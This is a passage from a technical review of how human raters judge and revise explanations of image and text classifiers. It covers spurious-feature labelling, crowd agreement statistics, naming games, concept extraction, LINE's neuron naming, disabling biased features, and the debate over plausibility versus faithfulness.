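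This is good evidence that a spurious feature keeps its meaning over the 65 strongest photographs. Workers didn't see the 55 photographs in between, but a feature that detects the same thing at both ends probably detects it in the middle too. The check didn't cover weaker activations or the 1,000 features judged core. Singla and Feizi nevertheless used the heatmaps of both spurious and core features to mark regions in 52,521 images.

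The labeller for Neuhaus and colleagues marked a component as spurious only if it met three conditions:

1. The synthesised image mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class.
2. The five training images with the highest contributions all showed that thing.
3. The heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

The screen also showed the network's probability for the class on every picture, including the synthesised one, which gave the people judging a feature some evidence about whether the network used it.

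Each class took about 45 seconds, or 4.5 seconds per component, and all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. Crowd workers spent far longer on each feature. Singla and Feizi paid \$0.10 per task and report average earnings of \$8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per answer if bonuses are excluded. The five answers for each feature therefore took almost four minutes in total.

The expert marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed them and rejected 15, leaving 322. The review could remove components marked by mistake, but it couldn't add spurious ones the expert had missed, because the second person never looked at the other 9,663. The second person also knew that a colleague had marked everything on the list, which may have made agreement more likely.

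Reviewing a random sample of the unmarked components could have provided an estimate of the misses. If a sample of 300 contained none, it would be unlikely that more than 1% of the unmarked components, or about 97, were misses. At the first labeller's speed, reviewing them would have taken less than half an hour.

Neuhaus and colleagues say the crowd study had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. The experts and the crowd judged different features, so this doesn't show that experts are better raters.

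### Combining answers and reporting disagreement

Taking the majority of several answers helps if raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, the majority of five 94% and the majority of nine 98%. With five raters, the majority would still be wrong on about 67 of 1,160 features. Independence is also an optimistic assumption. If a misplaced heatmap misleads one rater, it will probably mislead the others, and adding raters won't help.

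A majority verdict also discards the margin of the vote, so a feature that all five workers call spurious gets the same label as one that only three do. A close vote could mean that one rater was careless, that the question was ambiguous or that the feature responds to two things. The feeder component, for example, also covers red flowers, so two careful raters could describe it differently. It is better to publish the votes for every feature and collect more answers where they are close.

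The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The crowd judged 14% of the features spurious. Two raters who ignored the pictures and answered "spurious" at random 14% of the time would still agree on 76% of the features. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the two raters agreed on 85% of the features, kappa would be only about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

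A report should also state how many people took part and how many answers they gave. Singla and Feizi write that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each. That makes about 1,160 answers, whereas five answers for each of 1,160 features would make 5,800. The two examples they print each include reasons from five workers, so they probably counted each task only once in the average. The difference affects any estimate of how strongly a few busy workers influenced the results.

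Raters also need a way to say that a picture makes no sense. The main crowd task had only three answers, and each assumed that the red region had a recognisable focus, so a worker who saw nothing recognisable still had to pick one. When Neuhaus and colleagues sorted photographs for Spurious ImageNet, they included a "trash" category for pictures too unusual to use.

### Letting annotators form their own groups

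Annotators in Interactive Naming could leave out whatever they couldn't interpret, and they left out a lot. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gave five annotators heatmaps for photographs of 12 bird species, with 44 to 60 photographs per species. For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of the companion network's five features that made up at least 90% of the positive part of the species' score. This set usually contained one to three features.

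Each annotator saw all the heatmaps for a species at once, unsorted by feature, and had to decide from the pictures which ones belonged together. Annotators could create, name and merge groups, and move heatmaps between them. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that people label more efficiently when they see many items together. It also suits a task in which nobody knows the categories in advance. The researchers asked for groups that applied to at least three images and removed the smaller ones that some annotators made.

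In most species, annotators left about 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five annotators named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none did. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background with no clear meaning. Others were readable but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group. If the task had forced a choice, annotators would have had to label all of these, and the results would not have shown which ones were unreadable.

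To compare two annotators, the researchers matched the groups that shared the most heatmaps. Suppose one annotator puts 25 heatmaps under "open wing" and 15 under "body", while another puts all 40 under "wing". If each group can match only one other, "wing" matches "open wing" and the agreement is 25 out of 40, or 0.63. If a group can match several smaller ones, the agreement is 1.

Agreement averaged 0.78 when each group had one partner and 0.91 when groups could split. These figures cover only the heatmaps that both annotators had named, so they leave out the hardest cases.

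Annotators agreed less on names than on groups. When each group had one partner, the two names meant the same thing for only 57% of the matched heatmaps. The figure rose to 98% when the researchers also accepted names where one covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". That is a generous standard. Some of the remaining pairs were incompatible, such as "tail" and "wing". Exact agreement also depended heavily on which annotators were compared. For the common tern, it ranged from 6% for one pair to 97% for another.

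Counting identical words would therefore understate how much people agree about a feature. Asking a second group of raters to sort the same heatmaps would test a feature's name better than asking them to type a name themselves.

The groups also often don't match the network's own features. For each feature, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured the share of its named heatmaps that fell into its largest group. The average ranged from 0.37 for the common tern to 0.77 for the red-winged blackbird. At a share of 0.37, a single name for each feature would be wrong for most of the heatmaps, even though the annotators could readily name each heatmap.

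Once the groups have names, they can summarise how the network handles a species. For one annotator, "eye" was the whole explanation for 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that this could worry or reassure a user, depending on whether the user knows that the eye is enough to identify the bird.

### Interpretable Network Visualizations

Bianchi and colleagues hid the class as well as most of the picture. Their method, Interpretable Network Visualizations (INV), explains one photograph at a time and shows what several layers of a convolutional network respond to. For each layer it works as follows:

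1. Compute each channel's Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class, and drop the channels whose weight is negative, zero or very small.
2. Compress each remaining channel's grid with PCA and then with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in a few dimensions.
3. Group channels that are active in the same region, using hierarchical clustering. This starts with every channel on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups.
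4. Choose the number of groups (from three to eight, for example) that best separates them.
5. Merge each group into one heatmap, called a cluster map, and give it the total weight of its channels.

The merging step keeps the link to Grad-CAM exact. If $A^j$ is the grid of channel $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $C_i$ is a cluster, the cluster's weight and map are

$$w_{C_i}=\sum_{j\in C_i}w_j,\qquad A_{C_i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in C_i}w_jA^j}{w_{C_i}}$$

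and the weighted sum over the $n$ clusters equals the weighted sum over the channels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{C_i}A_{C_i}=\sum_k w_kA^k$$

For example, two channels with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 form a cluster with weight 0.4 and the map $0.75A^1+0.25A^2$. Multiplying the map by the cluster's weight gives back $0.3A^1+0.1A^2$. The Grad-CAM heatmap is this sum with negative values set to zero, so clustering divides the heatmap into parts without changing it.

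The equality covers only the channels in the clusters, and Bianchi and colleagues also discarded clusters with a low total weight. In the last convolutional layer, the remaining clusters contained 14.6% of the channels and 78.4% of the weight. In one earlier layer, only 65.2% of the weight remained. The maps people saw therefore add up to most of the Grad-CAM heatmap, and they leave out any channel that counted against the class.

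The method also groups the channels separately for each image, so the second cluster in one image has no fixed counterpart in the next. Only the names connect clusters across images, which makes the quality of the names especially important.

#### Deep Reveal

To collect names, Bianchi and colleagues built an online game called Deep Reveal. They had trained a VGG-16 network on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. They produced 1,954 cluster maps from nine layers and fifty correctly classified photographs. The game had 210 players, most of them computer engineering students.

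A player sees only the part of a photograph that a cluster map highlights and has to guess the class from a random selection of the network's classes. If this is too hard, the player can uncover more of the picture up to five times, losing points each time, and can then give up. After guessing, the player types in the features that helped. The game doesn't offer a list of words because a list might suggest things the player hadn't noticed. It also includes extra test pictures to identify players whose answers aren't trustworthy.

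The mask keeps players from naming the scene instead of the highlighted part. De Santis and Bianchi, who describe an earlier version of the method, explain that someone who sees a whole football pitch may write "soccer field" for a region that contains only grass.

Software then removes the class name from the answers, groups similar words by meaning and chooses one word for each group. A label's score is the number of times players gave it, minus 0.1 for every hint they had used. If only players who guessed the wrong class gave the label, its score is divided by four. When two cluster maps in a layer have the same top label, the method merges them.

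Suppose four players type "cross" after using three hints in total, and five others type "sky" without hints but guess the wrong class. "Cross" scores 3.7 and "sky" scores 1.25, so the map gets the label "cross" although more players typed "sky".

Something similar may have happened in an example that Bianchi and colleagues discuss. In a photograph of a church, one map's top labels included "steeple" and "cross", but the map focused more on the sky. They attribute such errors to players trying to guess the class, especially when the region contains few clues. The hints may add to the problem. A player who starts with sky and uncovers the picture until a steeple appears will truthfully report that the steeple helped, even if it lies outside the original region.

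The game therefore measures which visible features help a person recognise the class, which isn't quite the same as what the cluster responds to. The two coincide for a bird feeder, because a player who saw only a feeder might well guess "hummingbird" and type "feeder". But when the network uses a cue that people don't associate with the class, players who see it will tend to guess wrong, and the scoring then discounts their descriptions. An auditor looking for unexpected shortcuts would do better to count every description equally and record the guesses separately.

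Players rated the game's usability at 80.9 out of 100, between good and excellent on that scale, but found the work fairly demanding. Some pictures were much harder than others, and players didn't always know the name of what they saw. Bianchi and colleagues suggest including experts, although they warn that expert vocabulary could make the network's features seem more specific than they are.

Naming the features also makes it possible to combine photographs into an explanation of a class. For "tench", a freshwater fish, one of the main features in the last layer was named "person". A TCAV test with example pictures of people confirmed that the concept raised the score for "tench".

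#### The survey

Bianchi and colleagues also asked 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, to compare INV with other explanations of the same four photographs. Besides Grad-CAM, these were LIME, which changes parts of the input and observes the prediction, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the pixels. A simplified INV showed only the last layer, with one label per map. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

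| | Understandable | Useful | Trustworthy | Informative | Satisfying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.62 | 5.02 | 5.57 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.56 | 4.00 | 4.39 |
| SHAP | 4.95 | 4.87 | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| Simplified INV | 6.05 | 5.90 | 5.76 | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| INV | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.74 | 5.82 | 5.83 |

INV scored significantly higher than all the other methods only on informativeness. On the other four scales, the differences between INV, its simplified version and Grad-CAM were small enough to be due to chance. INV shows labelled maps for nine layers, while Grad-CAM shows a single heatmap, so people would probably find INV more informative even if some of the labels were wrong. The survey didn't ask participants to check whether a map labelled "steeple" showed a steeple.

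## Using the judgements to revise the explanation or the network

Suppose raters mark the feeder feature as spurious for "hummingbird" and point out that it also responds to red flowers. Researchers can correct the description by renaming the feature "bird feeder or red flowers", or change the network so that it no longer uses the feature.

After changing the network, researchers have to recompute the explanation. How much of the old explanation still holds depends on which part of the network changed. If researchers disable one feature in the last hidden layer and retrain only the output layer, the other features still respond to the same inputs, so their names still apply. But their weights to the class are new, so their contributions and ranks may change. If researchers retrain the whole network, the features can change, and their names may no longer fit.

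The two kinds of revision also need different tests. A new name is an improvement if it predicts more accurately which images will activate the feature, while a new network is an improvement if it makes fewer of the mistakes people objected to without making more elsewhere.

### Correcting the description

Raters can rename, split or merge features. Merging can change a ranking a lot. In the invented hummingbird table, the feeder unit has a mean contribution of 1.35 and ranks second. If there were instead two feeder units, contributing 0.70 and 0.65, both would rank below the leaf unit at 0.90. A rater who noticed that both respond to the same thing could merge them, and the merged feature would rank second again because contributions in the last hidden layer add up.

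Raters shouldn't reorder the list by hand, however. They don't see the weights, so their order would reflect what they think the network should use.

Splitting is harder, because the user needs a way to tell the system what the two parts are. Zhao, Xu and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, built a system called ConceptExtract that lets users define a concept by example. It relies on active learning, in which a person labels a few items, a model trains on them, and the result guides which items to label next. The procedure has five steps:

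1. Cut the images into patches, run each patch through the network under study and record the activations of one layer.
2. Display the patches with similar ones close together. Coloured borders can mark patches from images that the network got wrong.
3. The user picks a few patches that show the concept and a few that don't, starting with four or five of each.
4. A small extra network, the concept extractor, trains on the recorded activations of these patches. It then gives every patch a score from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (concept present).
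5. The user looks for patches with confident but wrong scores, labels some of them and trains the extractor again.

Because the user labels only a few patches, the system flips, rotates and blurs them until it has 200 positive and 200 negative examples. One round of training takes about 50 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The user stops when nearly all the high-scoring patches show the concept and the low-scoring ones don't.

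The network under study never changes. Once the extractor works, the user can compute a TCAV score to see how often the concept raises a class logit, and check whether the network makes more mistakes on images that contain the concept. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that orange and black stripes were important to a ResNet-101 for both "tiger" and "tiger cat", which the network often confused. For the feeder component, a user could label feeders as positive and red flowers as negative, train an extractor and get a separate TCAV score for each.

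Standard active learning picks the patches the extractor is least certain about. In ConceptExtract, the user chooses the patches, guided by the scores. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this helps on photographs of roads with small obstacles, where each obstacle was already labelled by type. They compared extractors by precision, the share of the highest-scoring patches that contain the concept. Every user-guided extractor was more precise than the standard one, even with only eight positive and eight negative patches to the standard one's 22 of each. For an easy concept, "standard objects", about 3% of the data was enough for 80% precision among the top 100 patches. For "bobby cars", a kind of ride-on toy, precision fell below 50% beyond the top 50 patches even when the extractor trained on all the data.

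Users in this test also cropped the patches to the part that showed the concept. The standard version had no crops, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of cropping. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the interface help most. They also interviewed only one outside expert, who watched a walk-through by video call.

A failed extractor can indicate what a network has not learned to distinguish. When Zhao and colleagues took the activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, instead of the road network, precision in the top 50 patches rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for bobby cars and from 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The road network had learned only to separate road, obstacle and background, so its training probably never required it to tell a toy car from a dog. If an extractor for "bird feeder" failed on one layer, that layer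 might not represent feeders distinctly enough for any name to fit.

### Letting the network's response score the name

A rater who names a feature offers an opinion about a few pictures. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew and colleagues replace that opinion with a measurement, the neuron's response to generated pictures of the named concept. The loop works as follows:

1. Run 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. Start a scoreboard with the five class names that excite the neuron most and five random ones.
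2. Give the scoreboard to a language model, which proposes a new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five pictures of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network, average the neuron's activations and add the result to the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times. Then have the language model summarise the three best concepts in one phrase, score that too, and return the concept with the highest score.

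For a concept $t$ with generated pictures $P_t$, the score is just the mean activation $a_n$ of neuron $n$:

$$s_t=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{x\in P_t}a_n(x)$$

For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, the top names on the initial scoreboard were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model proposed "flat surface", on the grounds that these objects have flat surfaces and straight edges. That scored 0.11, the same as "leaf beetle", which was apparently one of the random starting names. In the next round it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no proposal in the remaining seven rounds scored close to that. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

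The measurement can refute a plausible name. A rater who saw pool tables and parallel bars might also have written "flat surface", and other raters might have agreed. LINE tested that name on pictures chosen without using the neuron, and the name failed. Generated pictures can also separate things that usually appear together in photographs, such as hummingbirds and feeders, by showing each alone. Someone still has to check the pictures, because an image generator trained on similar photographs might add a feeder to a picture of a hummingbird.

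A high score shows that the concept excites the neuron on average, but not that other things leave it inactive. A neuron that responds to every kind of sport could score well on "weightlifting". In the example, the loop never explained why pool tables excited the neuron, because the language model kept following the best-scoring idea. The score also uses only activations, so it doesn't measure whether the neuron affects any class logit.

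Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of several networks. Their main measure was the probability that a generated picture of the named concept excites the neuron more than a random photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95, and CLIP-Dissect, the next best, averaged 0.84. But LINE searches for names that do well on this kind of test, and it used the same image generator as the test. LINE still scored 0.93 with a different generator in the loop. Choosing the best name from the starting scoreboard, without the language model's proposals, gave 0.90, so the loop accounts for less than half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect. On average, the winning name came from the language model for 25% of neurons.

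A second test used only real photographs. It predicted each photograph's activation from how well the photograph matched the neuron's name in SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and correlated these predictions with the actual activations. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the best competing method. The starting scoreboard alone reached 0.045, so the loop added little. All the methods' names are therefore poor guides to how a neuron behaves over a whole dataset, even when they describe its strongest responses well.

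As a further check, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. The editor sometimes left the object in place or altered other parts of the scene, so a person had to inspect the results.

The loop's results also depend on the names it starts with. It did poorly on a neuron for graduation attire because none of the ImageNet names on its scoreboard was related to the feature. An auditor could reduce this risk by adding raters' suggestions to the scoreboard and using the network's response to choose among them.

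Interpretability agents give the language model more freedom. As Zaigrajew and colleagues describe it, MAIA gives a model that handles both text and images tools to choose example images, generate new ones and edit them. Such an agent can test what a name should cover, for instance by changing an object's colour to see whether the feature responds to colour or shape. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider this too expensive for a full dictionary of SAE latents. Their method first selects the few dozen latents that a task needs, which makes agent-run naming affordable. They still advise having a person check the names, partly because an accurately named latent can be a shortcut that the classifier shouldn't use.

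### Disabling features in a text classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used people's answers to change the network itself. The last hidden layer of each classifier had 30 features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly. Ten crowd workers answered a question about each cloud. The researchers trained three networks for each task from different random seeds and averaged the results.

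#### Checking the answers

The first experiment tested whether the workers could tell useful features from useless ones. For restaurant reviews, workers said whether each cloud conveyed mostly positive, partly positive, partly negative or mostly negative sentiment, or neither. An answer scored 2 or 1 if it matched the class that the feature's weights supported, −1 or −2 if it matched the opposite class, and 0 for "neither". The researchers sorted the 30 features by average score into ranks A, B and C, of ten features each, and then disabled whole ranks.

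They also did this for product reviews in four categories, with a slightly different score. The figures below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all the classes (1 is perfect). F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the network labels correctly with the share of the network's labels for that class that are correct.

| Disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
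| Nothing | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Rank A | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Rank B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Rank C | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |

In both tasks, disabling the rank A features did the most damage and disabling the rank C features did the least, so the workers' answers carried information about which features mattered. The small improvement from disabling the rank C features on restaurant reviews could be due to chance, since the three networks' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04.

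The product reviews also show why a low rank doesn't make a feature dispensable. Disabling the rank C features alone lowered the score by 0.008, but disabling them after the rank A features lowered it by another 0.075. The low-ranked features seem to have held information the network needed once the better ones were gone.

A low score can also have different causes. One rank C feature had an average score of −0.7. Some workers read its cloud as positive, while the network used it more for the negative class (a weight of 0.385, against 0.209 for the positive class). Those workers had understood the cloud, and their answers revealed a questionable weight. Other features score near zero because nobody can interpret the cloud.

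The result also depends on whether the display is accurate. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, disabling the rank B features on restaurant reviews hurt performance more than disabling the rank A features. They suspect that their word clouds for this kind of network didn't show what the features responded to. Many of the network's 30 features probably carried the same information, since disabling 20 of them lowered macro F1 by less than 0.05.

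#### The mask and the retraining

To disable features, the researchers added a mask $Q$ to the output layer. With $f$ for the list of 30 feature values, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for the biases, the class probabilities become

$$p=\text{softmax}\big((W\odot Q)\,f+b\big)$$

The mask has one entry for every weight and initially contains only ones. To disable feature $i$, the researchers set the $i$-th column of $Q$ to zero, which removes the feature's contribution to every class. They then froze the layers that compute the features and retrained the output layer on the original data.

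Retraining lets the remaining features make up for the lost ones. But it uses the same imperfect data that caused the problem, so a remaining feature with the same bias can gain weight.

#### Gender bias

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reduce gender bias in two tasks. In one, the network classified the subject of a short biography as a surgeon or a nurse. In the other, it classified posts as abusive or not, using data in which texts about women were often labelled abusive. Workers chose which class a word cloud suited or answered that it could be either. The researchers instructed them not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class, and disabled a feature unless the majority chose the class that its weights supported.

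They measured bias with the false positive equality difference (FPED), which adds up how far each gender's error rate is from the overall rate:

$$\text{FPED}=\sum_{t\in\{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}}\big|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\big|$$

FPR is the false positive rate for all texts, and FPR$_t$ is the rate for texts that contain words such as "he" and "husband" or "she" and "wife". In the biographies, a false positive is a surgeon whom the network labels a nurse. Suppose the network mislabels 5% of all surgeons, 2% of those with male words in their biographies and 12% of those with female words. The FPED is then |0.05 − 0.02| + |0.05 − 0.12| = 0.10. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for false negatives, which are nurses whom the network labels surgeons.

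| Task | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, majority vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, majority vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

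On the biographies, following the workers' majority judgement reduced both measures of bias and lowered F1 only slightly. But some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mention both the occupation and the person's gender. Most workers had judged these features relevant because of the occupational part. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, which reduced bias further.

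On the abuse data, following the majority increased the bias. Many surviving features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The bias may have increased because the retrained output layer relied more heavily on these features once the others were gone. The annotator's stricter rule brought both bias measures slightly below their original values but lowered F1 by 0.04. The improvement in FPED, from 0.232 to 0.205, is no larger than the standard deviation between the three networks, so the evidence that the stricter rule helped is weaker than the evidence that the majority vote did harm.

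The researchers also tested the abuse networks on Wikipedia comments. The majority vote again increased bias, while the stricter rule reduced FNED but left FPED nearly unchanged.

The stricter rule succeeded because it asked a different question from the one the workers had answered. The workers judged whether a feature was relevant to its class, and a feature can be both relevant and biased. For the stricter rule, the annotator checked only whether a feature's phrases contained gendered words, which a program with a word list could also have done. The workers weren't careless, and more of them would probably have given the same answers.

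#### New kinds of text

The third experiment tested the networks on texts that differed from the training data. The networks learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup messages, where the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg, revealed the topic. The researchers disabled an average of 14.3 of the 30 features, following the majority judgement. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup messages, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects.

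An auditor who tested only on newsgroup messages would have rejected this change, because the names help on messages from the same groups and disabling them lowers the score there. The change helps only where the names are missing.

The effect was much smaller for product reviews, because most of the features in these networks were already relevant. The researchers disabled six features based on workers' answers, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which tend to appear in positive reviews of children's clothes. F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

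Neither of the last two experiments included networks with the same number of features disabled at random, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from the workers' choices and how much from having a smaller network. The method also requires more human work for larger networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues mention that the language model BERT has 768 features before its output layer, and with ten answers for each, a single audit would need 7,680 answers.

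### Removing a contribution from a single class

Zeroing a whole column of weights disables a feature for every class, which suits a classifier with two classes better than one with 1,000. The flower neuron mentioned earlier is spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy", so disabling it for every class would make the network worse at recognising daisies. SpuFix, the repair method of Neuhaus and colleagues, changes only the class for which a person marked a component as spurious.

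It uses the exact decomposition of the logit into PCA components. If $S_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$, the new logit is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

Whenever a marked component raises the logit, SpuFix subtracts the amount. It leaves negative contributions alone, and nobody has to retrain anything.

In the invented example with five feeder neurons, the component contributed 7.65 to the hummingbird logit in photographs with a feeder and −1.35 in the rest. SpuFix changes the first number to 0 and keeps the second. A feeder still raises the logit, but by 1.35 instead of 9.0. Some of the effect remains because the contributions are measured relative to the average hummingbird photograph, and SpuFix removes only what exceeds that average.

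On Spurious ImageNet, the repair raised the robust ResNet-50's mean AUC (its score for telling shortcut photographs from real examples of the class) from 0.630 to 0.763. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of this loss as a good sign, because cropping has removed the object from some test photographs of classes such as "puck", and the original network could classify these correctly only by relying on the surroundings.

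To transfer the repair to another network, they look for a direction in that network's activity that rises and falls with the marked component. With $\tilde\psi_k$ for the second network's contributions to class $k$ and $\bar{\tilde\psi}_k$ for their average, the direction is

$$b_l^{(k)}\propto\sum_{s\in I_k}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

scaled to length 1. Training images in which the original component is strongly active pull the direction towards whatever the second network does on those images. The human labels therefore carry over without anyone looking at the second network's features.

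The transferred repair helped much less. The mean AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 for a ConvNeXt-L and from 0.882 to 0.907 for a VOLO-D5, the largest gain among the non-robust networks in the main comparison. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. These networks relied less on the shortcuts before the repair, and the matched direction may capture only part of how they represent a feeder.

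The large gain for the robust network probably overstates the benefit. Neuhaus and colleagues used the same components to find the test photographs, so these are the pictures on which the components are most active and SpuFix subtracts the most. Feeder photographs from an independent source would give a fairer test. Reporting how often the repaired network still predicts "hummingbird" would also help.

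Feedback can also be used to retrain the whole network. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, which works with heatmaps of individual images instead of features. The user picks out images in which the network attends to the wrong objects and confirms a better region for each. Training then minimises the prediction error together with a penalty for attention outside the confirmed regions. Twelve engineers used DeepFuse to revise a gender classifier, and all got better accuracy and more reasonable heatmaps than with existing techniques. The accuracy gain is the more convincing result, because the training directly rewarded better heatmaps.

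### When to stop, and how to catch harm

A loop that revises a description needs a rule for when the description is good enough. Stammer and colleagues give explicit rules for a related problem. Their method adds one SAE latent at a time to a small set, aiming to reproduce the outputs of an existing classifier, and stops when any of these conditions holds:

- No remaining latent scores above a minimum.
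- The small set's accuracy is within a fixed margin of the original classifier's.
- Several rounds have passed with no improvement in either accuracy or explained variance.
- The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

It then returns the set that did best on held-out data, which may not be the last one. LINE similarly keeps the best name from all its rounds, and in the weightlifting example that name came from the third of ten rounds.

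Explained variance is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs $Y$ that the chosen features can reproduce. If $R$ is the part they fail to reproduce,

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{var}(R)}{\text{var}(Y)}$$

An auditor could apply the same measure to a list of features behind the hummingbird logit. If the top eight explain 90% of the logit's variation and a ninth adds almost nothing, showing raters the ninth probably isn't worth their time. But a rare feature such as the feeder can add little to this figure and still cause serious mistakes, so the measure is better for summarizing the class than for finding faults.

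Changes to the network need stricter rules, because they can do harm that nobody was looking for. For example, the abuse classifier became more biased after the majority vote, but its F1 fell only slightly. The increase in bias was visible only in the separate error rates for texts about men and women.

For the feeder, it would be useful to test four groups of photographs before and after the change:

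| Photographs | What a good repair should do |
| --- | --- |
| Feeders without a bird | Fewer "hummingbird" answers |
| Hummingbirds at feeders | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Hummingbirds away from feeders | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Bees, flowers and other birds | No new mistakes |

Before the change, the auditor should decide how much each result may worsen. One reasonable rule is to accept a change only if the intended measure improves by more than it varies between training runs and no group gets worse by more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.05 for each bias measure, the majority's changes to the abuse classifier would have failed this rule, because FPED rose by 0.071.

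Repeated testing on the same photographs makes the results less reliable. If an auditor tries 20 changes and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. A separate set that nobody uses until the end gives a more accurate estimate. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues introduced their stricter rule after seeing the majority rule's results and evaluated both rules on the same test texts, so a fresh set would have strengthened their case. If the network will be used on other kinds of input, the held-out data should include some of them, as it did with web pages for the newsgroup classifier.

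A log of every change lets the auditor identify and undo a harmful one later. Each entry should record the version of the network, the feature and its index, the pictures and question shown to raters, their votes, the rule that turned the votes into a decision, and the results for every group before and after the change. Making one change at a time is also safer. After each change, the auditor should run the ranking again, because another feature may have taken over the disabled one's role. If the feeder feature is gone from the list and a unit for red flowers has risen to second place, the network may have replaced one shortcut with another.

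## How people can agree on a wrong explanation

Suppose five raters look at the top-ranked features for "hummingbird" and all five say that the features make sense. It is tempting to conclude that the list explains how the network recognises hummingbirds, but that conclusion depends on all of the following:

1. The raters judged what the pictures show, and neither the class name nor their own earlier answers swayed them.
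2. The pictures are typical of what each feature responds to.
3. Each feature reflects something the network learned.
4. The network uses each feature for the class.
5. The features that the raters rejected don't matter to the network.

The raters' agreement supports at most the first point, and only weakly, because a misleading screen can mislead all five in the same way. Some researchers would still want the raters' approval, because they think an explanation is useful only if it makes sense to people.

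### The argument over plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, argues that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand how the model reaches its decisions, so they can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how the decision should work, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons the model never used. They suggest this may be the worst possible case.

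*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) goes further and advises against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainable AI (XAI) methods at all. The practice is common. Jin et al. cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most popular of twelve criteria.

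Jin and colleagues distinguish between changing the network to make its explanations more plausible and changing only the explanation method. If the network changes, it may learn features closer to the ones people use, and its predictions may improve. If only the explanation method changes, the predictions stay the same, but the explanations of wrong predictions also become more convincing. Jin and colleagues call these misleading explanations. Choosing between two rankings of the same network's features by asking which list people prefer changes only the explanation.

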